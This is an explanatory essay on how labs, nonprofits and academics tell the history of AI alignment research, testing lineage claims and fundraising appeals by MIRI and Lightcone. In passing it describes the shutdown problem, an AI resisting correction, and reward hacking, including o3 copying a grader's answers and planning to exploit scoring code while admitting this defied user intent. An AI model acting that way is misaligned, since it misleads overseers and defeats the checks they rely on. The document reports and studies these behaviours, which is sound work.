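# Why institutions claim or deny descent from early AI alignment theory, and how to read their histories

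## Early alignment theory, the institutions that followed, and how each is paid

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Much of its early literature came from a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and from people around them. "Early theory" means what they wrote between roughly 2000 and 2016.

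Companies, universities and charities now put far more money into alignment than those writers ever had, and they give different accounts of how much their work owes to early theory. A retrospective is any published account of how the field came to its present work. It may appear in a laboratory's research paper, a nonprofit's appeal to donors or a professor's survey. A lineage claim is a statement that later alignment work descends from early theory. A lineage denial presents the later work as owing little or nothing to early theory, either outright or by omitting it where a reader would expect to find it.

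### What the early theorists proposed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced outsiders to the concern. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. So a machine much smarter than people would by default have reason to take resources people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

MIRI supplied a list of research problems to go with the argument. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (December 2014), MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein drew much of their account of the danger from Bostrom, chapter by chapter, and asked what mathematicians could do about it before a superintelligent machine existed. Their revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers six topics, with fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem.

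| Topic | Problem | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? |
| | Ontology identification | Given a goal stated in terms of, say, atoms, how can an agent find the atoms in its own model of the world? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | How should an agent work out what would happen under each action open to it, when it will take only one? |
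| | Logical counterfactuals | If this program had chosen otherwise, what would other programs have done, copies of it included? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited computing time keep its probabilities for logical statements roughly consistent? |
| | Logical priors | What probabilities should it start from? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter one whose moves it cannot predict? |
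| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent be confident in another that reasons as it does, without running into paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning reflects the fact that the reasoner may be dangerously flawed and need correcting? |
| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on command without any incentive to cause or prevent the command? |
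| | Domesticity | How can designers give an agent an incentive to keep its effects on the world small? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build, from raw sense data, a layered picture of the world in which it can locate the things people value? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system detect what its training examples leave open? |
| | Operator modeling | How can a system model its operators well enough to extract their preferences? |
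| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

The decision-theory problems show the style. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The copy cannot choose differently from the original, but standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, so it recommends betrayal to both. A better theory would have to settle what else changes when the agent's choice changes, and what counts as a copy. For example, it would have to settle whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts, or one that matches the agent's choices 98% of the time.

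Corrigibility has a toy case too, the "shutdown problem". The designer wants to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein thought that adding a penalty for deceiving the operators would fail, because the agent would still have an incentive to resist modification and could avoid the penalty by staying outside the technical definition of "deception".

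Their case for doing the mathematics first relies on a comparison with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but they argued that without the idea of it, nobody could justify much confidence in a practical chess program. They wanted similar foundations for general intelligence. They kept to problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment more than on AI in general, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because plenty of people already worked on it. Since the list omits work they thought important, a later writer who judges early theory by what the list includes or omits will misjudge it. They also conceded that their work might turn out to be irrelevant.

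Some readers doubted the agenda's order of work. In a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one commenter argued that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started LessWrong in 2009, and much early theory first appeared there.

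MIRI's 2014 research agenda report appears in bibliographies under both 2014 and 2017. In July 2016 MIRI added a note to its release post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), explaining that the report would appear in a 2017 anthology under the "Agent Foundations" title, which would help distinguish it from a second agenda. "Agent foundations" has since become the usual name for MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent would think, decide and remain correctable. The report's wording also changed. In the original, it is crucial in safety-critical applications "that the theory come first"; in the revision, it is crucial "that certain theoretical insights come first". Quoting the second wording under the first date makes the original programme look more modest than it was.

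### How work on trained models differs

The second agenda was MIRI's own step towards machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples or rewards instead of having it written by hand. MIRI allotted about half of its time to this agenda (*New paper*, 2016). Taylor and co-authors (2016) built the agenda's eight research areas around two ideas, value specification and error tolerance, whose names they took from Soares and Fallenstein.

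Most later alignment research is empirical and starts from an existing trained model. Researchers choose a behaviour, build a test that yields a number, change the training or the instructions, and run the test again. They learn something about that model under those conditions, and anyone with access can check it. Whether the result holds for a much smarter system is a separate question, and the one the early theorists cared about most. The subject matter can still overlap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for having systems learn from feedback what their users want, credits earlier "taxonomies and problem definitions" and names Soares and Fallenstein among several others. The credit is for stating the problem, not for the method.

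### Who tells the history, and who pays them

In 2015 MIRI was the clearest example of a theory-focused group, an organisation whose standing rests mainly on conceptual or mathematical alignment work. It is funded by donations. In its year-end appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning the public and working on governance. The appeal, its first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million. MIRI wrote that it did not know how many past funders would support the new work. A bestselling book by Soares and Yudkowsky cannot replace their donations, since by MIRI's account it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

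The donors and the early readers overlap. The rationalist community is the loose social network that grew up around LessWrong and its interest in reasoning well. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members rank AI risk near the top of their priorities. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a large grantmaker close to that movement, and it has paid for alignment research both at MIRI and in universities. Institutions that give conflicting histories of the field can therefore share a funder. Not all of these readers came for the mathematics. A post on the effective altruism forum, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, recommended that effective altruists read section 5 of the agenda, which explains why the work should start early.

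Laboratories, the companies that build the largest models, answer to more people. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns, is the best documented because it had to describe its risks before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and that neither had a long-term contract. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) says the listed risks include the possible loss of key staff, trouble with regulators and damage to reputation, and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

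Those audiences may not want the same history. A recruit who worries about catastrophe may like to hear that the company stands in a long line of people who worried about it. An investor may prefer a firm whose safety work is ordinary engineering. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, thought he saw both pulls in the share filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* he judged that the company wanted to claim a big mission and also to sound as much as possible like a normal business. (He writes for readers who already take AI risk seriously, and they are an audience too.)

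According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either, so it would be too simple to conclude that investors dictate what Anthropic publishes, although they can sell their shares and the company has to care about that.

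Academics need reviewers to accept their papers, colleagues to cite them and committees to award them grants. Who those reviewers and colleagues are depends a good deal on whether they work in AI safety or AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into these two camps, with safety covering control and catastrophic risk, and ethics covering fairness and present harms. By their measure, about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure probably overstates the separation, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides, and the count leaves out preprints, which matter a great deal in this field. Even so, someone writing for safety reviewers will face different expectations about whom to cite than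 someone writing for ethics reviewers. Roytburg and Miller also give their own history, in which safety begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and becomes technical with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and which leads up to a proposal that the two camps should work together.

Critics of alignment research depend on readers and on the standing of their own fields, often AI ethics or the social study of technology. Roytburg and Miller describe one of their main charges as the "distraction argument", which holds that focusing on unlikely future disasters draws talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now. Critics who make this argument have interests of their own, though these don't make it wrong. They compete for the same talent and money, and they have some reason to play up the field's descent from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, since a speculative ancestry makes the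 whole field look speculative.

### Why fields write their own histories

Historians noticed long ago that scientists' histories of their own subjects serve the interests of the people who write them. Graham, Lepenies and Weingart (1983), in *Functions and Uses of Disciplinary Histories*, collected cases from physics, geology, psychology, classical philology and several other subjects. Their *Epilogue* (1983) lists the uses they found: strengthening one approach to science, identifying a new discipline, establishing links with older philosophical systems, and announcing a conceptual overturn. They concluded that most of these uses come under "legitimation", or showing that an enterprise deserves its place. According to the volume's description, older histories of science praised a few forerunners and also reminded scientists whom they had better forget. An institution can likewise seek legitimacy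 by claiming ancestors if it wants depth, or by announcing a break if it wants to look new.

The classic account of how such a history goes wrong is *The Whig Interpretation of History*, by the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield (1931). Butterfield criticised writers who described England's past as the steady advance of Protestants and Whigs, the party of parliamentary liberty, towards the present day. In the preface he called the result "the ratification if not the glorification of the present".

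The fault develops gradually. A general history can't include everything, so the writer abridges, keeping whatever resembles the present. The writer then draws a line through the remaining events and eventually mistakes it for a chain of causes. Along the way, the writer labels some earlier idea a "root" or an "anticipation" of a modern one, though the likeness may be misleading. Butterfield's remedy was to ask why people in the sixteenth century persecuted one another, instead of asking, as the Whig historian does, whom we must thank for religious liberty. For alignment, that means asking what Soares and Fallenstein thought they were doing in 2014, and who read them, rather than who deserves the credit for the field.

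"Whig history" has since gained a second meaning. *Whigs and Stories* (Jardine 2003) traces how historians of science made the term a routine reproach by the mid-1970s, and finds that they mostly used it against writers who describe past people in categories those people did not have. Butterfield himself was worried about selection. Alignment retrospectives are open to both faults, and the new name for the 2014 agenda slightly encourages the use of later categories. Jardine also records a fair reply from the historian Henry Guerlac, who, in an exchange over a 1961 conference paper, accepted the warning but insisted on a right to be especially curious about the early thought that prepared the way for modern science. Looking for ancestors is legitimate as long as the writer has not settled on them beforehand.

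Collini (1988), in *"Discipline History" and "Intellectual History"*, adds rivalry. Quoting an earlier book he wrote with two colleagues, he compares such histories to a general handing out medals after a campaign. Competing parties can each assemble a team of great predecessors "to legitimate the claims of the current protagonists in the struggle for power". He makes an exception for practitioners who return to old texts for other reasons, such as building a theory, and many citations in alignment papers surely have such purposes.

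None of these historians was writing about AI, and alignment is easier to study than their cases because most of the people involved are alive and much of what they wrote is online and dated. A reader can therefore compare a retrospective with a different account that the same documents would also support. For example, a laboratory's method might be described as growing out of MIRI's problem list, or as something the laboratory's staff arrived at with little attention to MIRI. Either version might make donors, customers, reviewers or readers think less of the teller. If the teller had a lot to lose by choosing the other version, the published one may still be true, but that is where the documents need the closest reading.

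## How to work out what a lineage claim asserts and whether motive shaped it

A lineage claim can make several assertions in one sentence, and they may need different evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with having "first articulated" alignment as a preventive agenda separate from building more capable AI. Navaie says two other groups "later elaborated" it, including the team that wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

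"First" is a doubtful claim about dates. Navaie cites Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014, but Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that intelligent systems would need careful design to keep them from doing harm. "Elaborated" implies that the later groups worked from Bostrom's idea, which dates alone can't establish.

Derivation means that the later work used the earlier idea and that documents show it. Anticipation means that the earlier idea resembles the later finding, but no document shows that anyone used it. A later work can derive from an earlier one in some respects and only resemble it in others, so it helps to split the claim into six parts before looking for evidence.

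| Part | What the claim asserts | What would show derivation | What would show only anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The later name comes from the earlier writing | The later author credits the earlier use when defining the term | Both texts use the same or a similar word |
| Problem | Later researchers took their question from earlier ones | The later work cites the earlier statement of the problem, or drafts and letters discuss it | An earlier writer described the same difficulty |
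| Prediction | Researchers tested something because early theorists had forecast it | A dated forecast specific enough to fail, and a later author who gives it as the reason for the test | The dated forecast alone |
| Method | Later techniques adapt earlier ones | The later work reuses a proof, procedure or piece of code and credits it | Two procedures have a similar design |
| People | Early theorists taught, advised or became the later researchers | Acknowledgements, job histories, first-hand accounts of conversations | The two groups moved in the same circles |
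| Money | Funders who shared the early concern paid for the later work | A grant record that states its purpose | One funder supports both groups |

### Reward hacking, part by part

Suppose a retrospective claims that research on reward hacking descends from early alignment theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a numerical reward. Designers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting that measure instead of doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.

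*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made "avoiding reward hacking" one of five research problems and called reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments on electrical self-stimulation of the brain. In AI it means that an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. The paper cites three papers on how to avoid wireheading, and cites one of them again in its list of work by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. These citations establish derivation, at least for the term "wireheading". The paper uses "reward hacking" without saying who coined it, so a retrospective that credits the paper with the coinage needs separate evidence.

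The meaning of "reward hacking" has since drifted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, applies the term to any way a model cheats on a task. It notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests. METR also contrasts its cases with an older one, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That program could not have known it was cheating, because it knew nothing of what its designers intended. OpenAI's model o3, by contrast, planned to return the scoring system's stored answer instead of computing one. When METR then asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

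The vocabulary that runs from wireheading to o3 covers several different behaviours. Relabeling is giving new work an old name, or an old idea a new name, which makes the work seem to owe more or less to earlier ideas than it does. It can happen unintentionally.

The general problem predates early alignment theory and originated outside it. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. People now shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Versions of Campbell's law, which is similar, date from 1969.

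Amodei and colleagues cite the economics literature for the law and apply it to their robot. Normally the robot uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, so bleach consumption is a fair measure of cleaning. That correlation holds only while nothing is optimising for bleach use, because a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

Engineers had also met the problem in practice. Amodei and colleagues recount a case in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Engineers didn't need a theory of superintelligence to notice this. But the narrower problem of an agent that tampers with its own reward mechanism, such as a game-playing program that alters the sensor counting its score, reached the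 2016 paper through the wireheading literature. So "the problem" has to be divided into parts before anyone can say where it came from.

The predictions support a claim of descent less well than its defenders might expect. Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption", though he allowed for exceptions. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper, did foresee that a reinforcement learning agent might wirehead its reward function. But this remark appears in a note explaining that such agents are not the kind of advanced AI the paper is about and might never become superintelligent. The remark looks like a successful forecast when quoted without the rest of the note, but MIRI left the kind of system it correctly described out of its argument. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of how companies train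 their most capable models.

The later cases don't straightforwardly refute Omohundro either. When o3 rewrites METR's scoring code, it corrupts someone else's measurement. Whether that also counts as corrupting its own measurement depends on what o3 is pursuing, if anything, which nobody has settled.

Amodei and colleagues also predicted in *Concrete Problems* that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. If they were right, that counts as a success for early theory only if the paper is itself early theory. By the definition used here it isn't, because they worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Someone who includes the paper because of its date and citations will find the claim of descent much easier to defend, so it helps to find out which definition they use before checking anything else.

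The method is easiest to judge from a recent study. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models multi-step computing tasks in an isolated environment, logged every command, and had a hidden grader recompute the answers. Thaman then used fixed rules to search each log for six kinds of exploit. One task was to find identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps.

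Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3, which was then trained mainly on worked examples, exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman claims an association, not a cause. Closing the loopholes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate (83.2% before, 82.8% after). On harder versions of the tasks, every model's exploit rate rose, with the two Claude models reaching 1.8% and 1.2%.

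Thaman describes ten instances of each six-step task family per model, plus 35 longer chains. With so few observations, a single exploit would be about 1% or more of a family's total, yet V3's listed rate for one family is 0.4%. Rates that small must reflect unexplained weighting or extra runs.

Hacking rates also depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a benchmark of 21 games, reports that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its tendency to hack in another. METR found o3 hacking in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the entire scoring function.

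Nothing in Thaman's tools or references shows that the method derives from early alignment theory. Thaman got the numbers from command logs, hidden test data and significance tests, which are ordinary tools of software engineering and statistics. The paper's oldest reference is from 2020, and the paper doesn't cite Goodhart, *Concrete Problems*, Bostrom or MIRI.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant and monitor to see whether an agent exploits them. Some of the games in the later *Hack-Verifiable Environments* contain planted bugs for much the same purpose. The two ideas are closely alike, but it would take a citation or a first-hand account to show that the later one came from the earlier.

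The two periods are linked more by people than by citations. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues thank Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's machine learning agenda of the same year. They also thank Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, who four years later co-wrote the article that is Thaman's oldest reference. An idea could have passed between these people without being cited. Acknowledgements show that people were in contact, but seldom record what they said.

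Sometimes the only evidence of influence is someone's recollection. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026), an alignment researcher who was working at OpenAI at the time, discusses why its co-founder Ilya Sutskever moved into alignment research. Ngo's impression is that one of the main reasons was a talk at the company by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, after which Sutskever began to take "situational awareness", roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, seriously. Only Sutskever could confirm that the talk had this effect, though records could show that it took place.

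The funding is partly on record. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. People worried about the long-term dangers of AI therefore helped pay for the paper, but the grant does not show that they supplied its ideas. Thaman signs as an independent researcher, so the byline does not identify who paid for the 2026 experiments.

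A MIRI supporter who traces some of the field's vocabulary to early theory and a sceptic who finds no influence from that theory in a modern benchmark can therefore both be right. They contradict each other only if both make their claims about "reward hacking research" without saying which part they mean.

### Three tests for motive

Asking about motive becomes useful once a claim or omission goes beyond what the documents support. Having something to gain is not enough to show that motive shaped an account, since almost everyone who writes about this history gains something by it. Three other kinds of evidence can be stronger.

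One kind of evidence about motive is a reason that the teller has stated. Ngo writes that "in some sense the main goal" of an earlier paper of his was to make alignment concepts legible to machine learning researchers. He adds that Open Philanthropy and others, himself included, pushed hard for engagement with that field's way of thinking. His stated reason for putting older alignment ideas into machine learning terms was therefore to be understood, which is different from wanting to hide a debt, although both may have the same effect on a later reader's sense of the debt. A stated reason shows that a choice was deliberate. People rarely publish reasons that make them look bad, so the lack of a stated reason shows little.

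It is also evidence of motive if the teller gives different accounts to different audiences. The accounts should date from about the same time and concern the same part of the claim. A donor letter and a conference paper will differ in emphasis even when both are honest, so the reader should look for two statements that can't both be true, or for a fact that is central in one account and missing from another where it matters just as much.

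Ngo gives a small example from his own time at OpenAI, where he internally criticised the company's work on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He doesn't remember whether he also criticised it publicly at the time, and he wishes he had clearly done so. Colleagues and outsiders may therefore have formed different ideas of what he thought. He doesn't say why he might have held back in public, and tact towards colleagues would explain it as well as career interest would.

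The last test is whether the account changed when the incentive did. This takes two dated lists, one of what the teller said and one of what the teller stood to gain, such as a new funder, a new job or a share sale. For example, the revised version of MIRI's 2014 agenda states less firmly than the original that theory must come first. MIRI had begun its machine learning agenda between the two versions, so it had some reason to soften its wording. But it may have changed its mind, in which case the new wording was more accurate than the old. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, but drafts or editors' comments from those years could.

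### Innocent explanations, and how to tell them apart

Thaman's reference list, for example, leaves out Bostrom and MIRI. There are at least five possible innocent explanations for this, though a suspicious reader might suppose that a researcher submitting to a machine learning conference wanted to look respectable.

Perhaps the author didn't know the older writing, much of which appeared on forums rather than in journals. A reader can test this by looking for other forum posts in the references. Thaman cites one from December 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. So there was no rule against citing forums, though someone who reads recent posts may never have seen those from 2012.

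Page limits are a common excuse for not citing earlier work, but often a weak one, because the large machine learning conferences generally don't count references towards the limit. If the author's thesis or a longer version of the paper does acknowledge the earlier work, the paper probably left it out for lack of space.

Custom explains more than motive does, because experimental papers tend to cite the nearest recent work. A reader can check for this by looking at what else is missing. Thaman also omits Goodhart and *Concrete Problems*, which no machine learning researcher would be embarrassed to cite, so the list leaves out older work whatever its origin. The suspicion of motive would be stronger if the list had included those two and omitted only MIRI and Bostrom.

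Independent discovery is a serious possibility whenever an idea is simple, and the idea that agents exploit bad measures is simple enough that economists and circuit designers could have reached it separately. Dated drafts can help show whether an idea was discovered independently. Shared peculiarities can too, because two writers may well reach the same general point independently but are much less likely to share an odd example, an unusual name or a mistake.

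Another possibility is that the writer sincerely believes the claim, for example that the history of reward hacking starts in 2020. The best check is what the writer said when nothing depended on it, or when saying it was against their interests. If they gave the same account before the incentive existed, the incentive can't have produced it.

The strongest evidence against motive in this case comes from MIRI itself. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report that MIRI published, could have mentioned that MIRI had been writing about wireheading more than a decade earlier. Rogero credits researchers at DeepMind with chronicling the early examples, cites nothing older than a 2018 study of chest X-rays, and claims no descent from MIRI's work. MIRI would seem to gain from claiming descent, and an author at a machine learning conference from staying silent, yet both leave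 out the same literature, which a habit of citing recent evidence explains in both cases.

If claiming descent and not claiming it both count as signs of self-interest, nothing MIRI could write would count against the hypothesis that self-interest shaped its account, so the hypothesis explains nothing. This is true even if MIRI now writes for policymakers and gains by looking up to date.

Accusations of motive need the same checks. Ngo thinks machine learning researchers resisted alignment ideas partly because the two fields used different concepts, so even "giving an AI an instruction in natural language" made little sense to people who expected goals to be reward functions. He also blames motivated reasoning, suggesting that accepting the ideas would have had big implications for the researchers' identity and career plans. This mixed explanation is more plausible than motive alone. Still,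 his example of motivated reasoning is a single essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, and Ngo was on the other side of the argument. It would help to know whether the same critics were just as hard on unfamiliar ideas that did not threaten their careers.

### Why a motive does not make a claim false

People often have good reasons to say true things. What a motive changes is how much the teller's word is worth by itself, and a little arithmetic makes this clear:

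odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the teller says it if it is true ÷ chance the teller says it if it is false)

Suppose the odds that some debt to early theory is real are even. A historian with no stake in the matter would assert the debt 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the historian's assertion raises the odds to four to one. A fundraiser who would assert it 80% of the time in either case leaves the odds even. The fundraiser's motive is a reason to disregard the testimony, but it doesn't lower the odds below even or affect the evidence from surviving documents. If that fundraiser told donors that *Concrete Problems* drew on earlier papers about wireheading, the motive would be plain, but the statement would still be true, as the paper's citations show.

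## How to read fundraising appeals by theory-focused groups

People who distrust theory-focused groups often reason that donors like to back people who were right, so a group that depends on donations will tell donors that its old theory predicted, or even produced, the research now under way at universities and companies. MIRI is a good test of this argument because its appeals are public and its work changed almost completely between 2015 and 2025.

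### MIRI's appeals ten years apart

In the summer of 2015 MIRI had three researchers and wanted more. Its executive director, Soares (2015), wrote that it had "a developed research agenda already in hand" and could shape the priorities of a new field. Much of his evidence was that respected people had begun to take an interest. In January the Future of Life Institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico where MIRI met leading AI academics and staff from Google DeepMind. The conference led to an open letter with a list of research priorities that, according to Soares, drew heavily on MIRI's work. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy then put $11.2 million into a grants programme, and MIRI researchers had a part in four of the grants. Soares wanted to build "more bridges into established academia" before the interest faded or shifted entirely to short-term problems such as driverless cars.

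His remark about the research priorities is a lineage claim that is easy to check against the document itself. Most of the appeal is about the future. Soares set five targets, from $250,000 (for one to three more researchers) to $6 million (for a second team working on a different approach from MIRI's own). He raised $631,957 from 263 donors, which passed the second target and was MIRI's largest total until then.

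In a December 2024 update for donors, MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it now wanted governments to suspend frontier AI research. It was no longer promoting a research agenda to donors, and the "track record" it claimed was in spreading ideas about extinction risk.

A year later MIRI asked for $6 million, mainly for a communications team and a governance team, and said it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". As evidence of success it cited its book's seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list, millions of views for interviews, and remarks by members of Congress that the book had affected their thinking. It also said that the ideas of rogue superintelligence and of AI systems being grown instead of crafted were spreading. The second idea describes modern machine learning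 and isn't among the problems of the 2014 agenda. MIRI did not claim that the laboratories' alignment research descends from its mathematics, or that experiments had supported the mathematics.

This appeal therefore relies very little on technical vindication, which counts against the simple fundraising story. But such vindication would probably have been no use to MIRI in 2025. If its theory had produced a successful research field, a donor might sensibly fund the field instead of a campaign to halt AI development. This explanation replaces the simple story with one in which a group claims credit for whatever work it currently wants funded. The second story fits both appeals, but it also fits a group that honestly describes the work it proposes to do, so a reader can't infer much about motive from it.

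MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, when, by its own account, it was receiving major donations. It gave up a programme that donors were funding without knowing whether they would fund the next one. A group that chose its research to attract donations would more likely have continued.

The 2025 appeal dates MIRI's technical period from 2000 to about 2022, which does look skewed. A 2016 Open Philanthropy account, which MIRI staff reviewed before publication, dated the shift to technical research to 2013. For several years before that, the organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had mainly written for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and helped to host a conference called the Singularity Summit. The 2025 dates make the technical period more than twice as long, so the decision to abandon it seems weightier.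 But they also leave out years of outreach, which would have been worth mentioning in a request for outreach money. Since the skew could both help and hurt the appeal, careless abridgement seems the more likely explanation.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had offered to match the first $1.6 million, paid the full match, bringing the total to $3.4 million of the $6 million target. The 155 earlier supporters who followed MIRI into the new work gave 62% of the donors' money. They averaged about $7,200 each, compared with about $3,500 for the 195 new donors.

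Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. He gave about 61% of the combined $16.3 million, and the 350 donors gave about 11%. MIRI thanked him but did not say why he gave. The wording of the public appeal may therefore have had little effect on most of the giving, so the total is poor evidence about which claims persuade donors.

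### Lightcone's claims for LessWrong

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, makes much larger claims. Its head, Oliver Habryka, began rebuilding the site in 2017 after years of neglect, and his team added the Alignment Forum in 2018. Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In an early appeal on Manifund, a funding site, Habryka wrote that Lightcone's work on the two forums had a major influence on the strategy of "basically everyone who is currently working on AI x-risk" (existential risk). He also wrote that LessWrong had shaped policy conversations "despite often not being directly cited". The appeal had a goal of $1 million and raised $82,005.

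Habryka asked for about $3 million in December 2024 in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which credits the organisation with "a substantial fraction of the positive effects of the field of AI safety". He hedged this claim heavily, guessing that the wider community around LessWrong had done about as much harm as good. He added that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five big AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI).

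His evidence varies widely in quality. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called a LessWrong guide to Paul Christiano's research "a major contributing factor" in his decision to work on it. This first-hand account names a text and an effect, so it supports derivation, at least through people. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that a series by two MIRI researchers had given him some understanding of what agent foundations was about, which shows that he read the series but not that he used it.

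Matt Clifford, who chairs a British research funding agency and had helped prepare an international AI summit, said on a podcast that the risks people wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong post. But he added that he didn't know how much of the similarity was causal, and Habryka quoted that caveat too. Without further evidence, the similarity shows only that the post anticipated these concerns. Habryka also pointed to Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answering a question about her "p(doom)", or estimated probability of catastrophe. He traces the term to LessWrong comments, which would establish only where the word came from.

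The evidence for the claim about company leaders has a different weakness. Lightcone's list includes Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who posted on LessWrong early and has credited Yudkowsky; Ilya Sutskever, who attended a workshop run by a related group in 2015; and Musk, who was influenced by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These examples are specific and checkable, but DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before Habryka rebuilt the site. Most of the list is evidence for the influence of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong's first users, whose reputation Lightcone inherited. A donor deciding whether to pay for another year of the site should give more weight to accounts like Hubinger's, which concerns a guide from 2018.

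Better evidence comes from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy of about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it considered promising. It asked them to pick the four items on a long list that had helped them most. About 125 picked 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, about 45 picked Yudkowsky's writing, and about 40 picked the rest of LessWrong. So roughly one in eight put the best-known early theorist among their main influences, which is a substantial share but far from "basically everyone". A site can also heavily influence someone without making their top four. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, warned that the method would miss harm because it selected people who had stayed in the field and done well.

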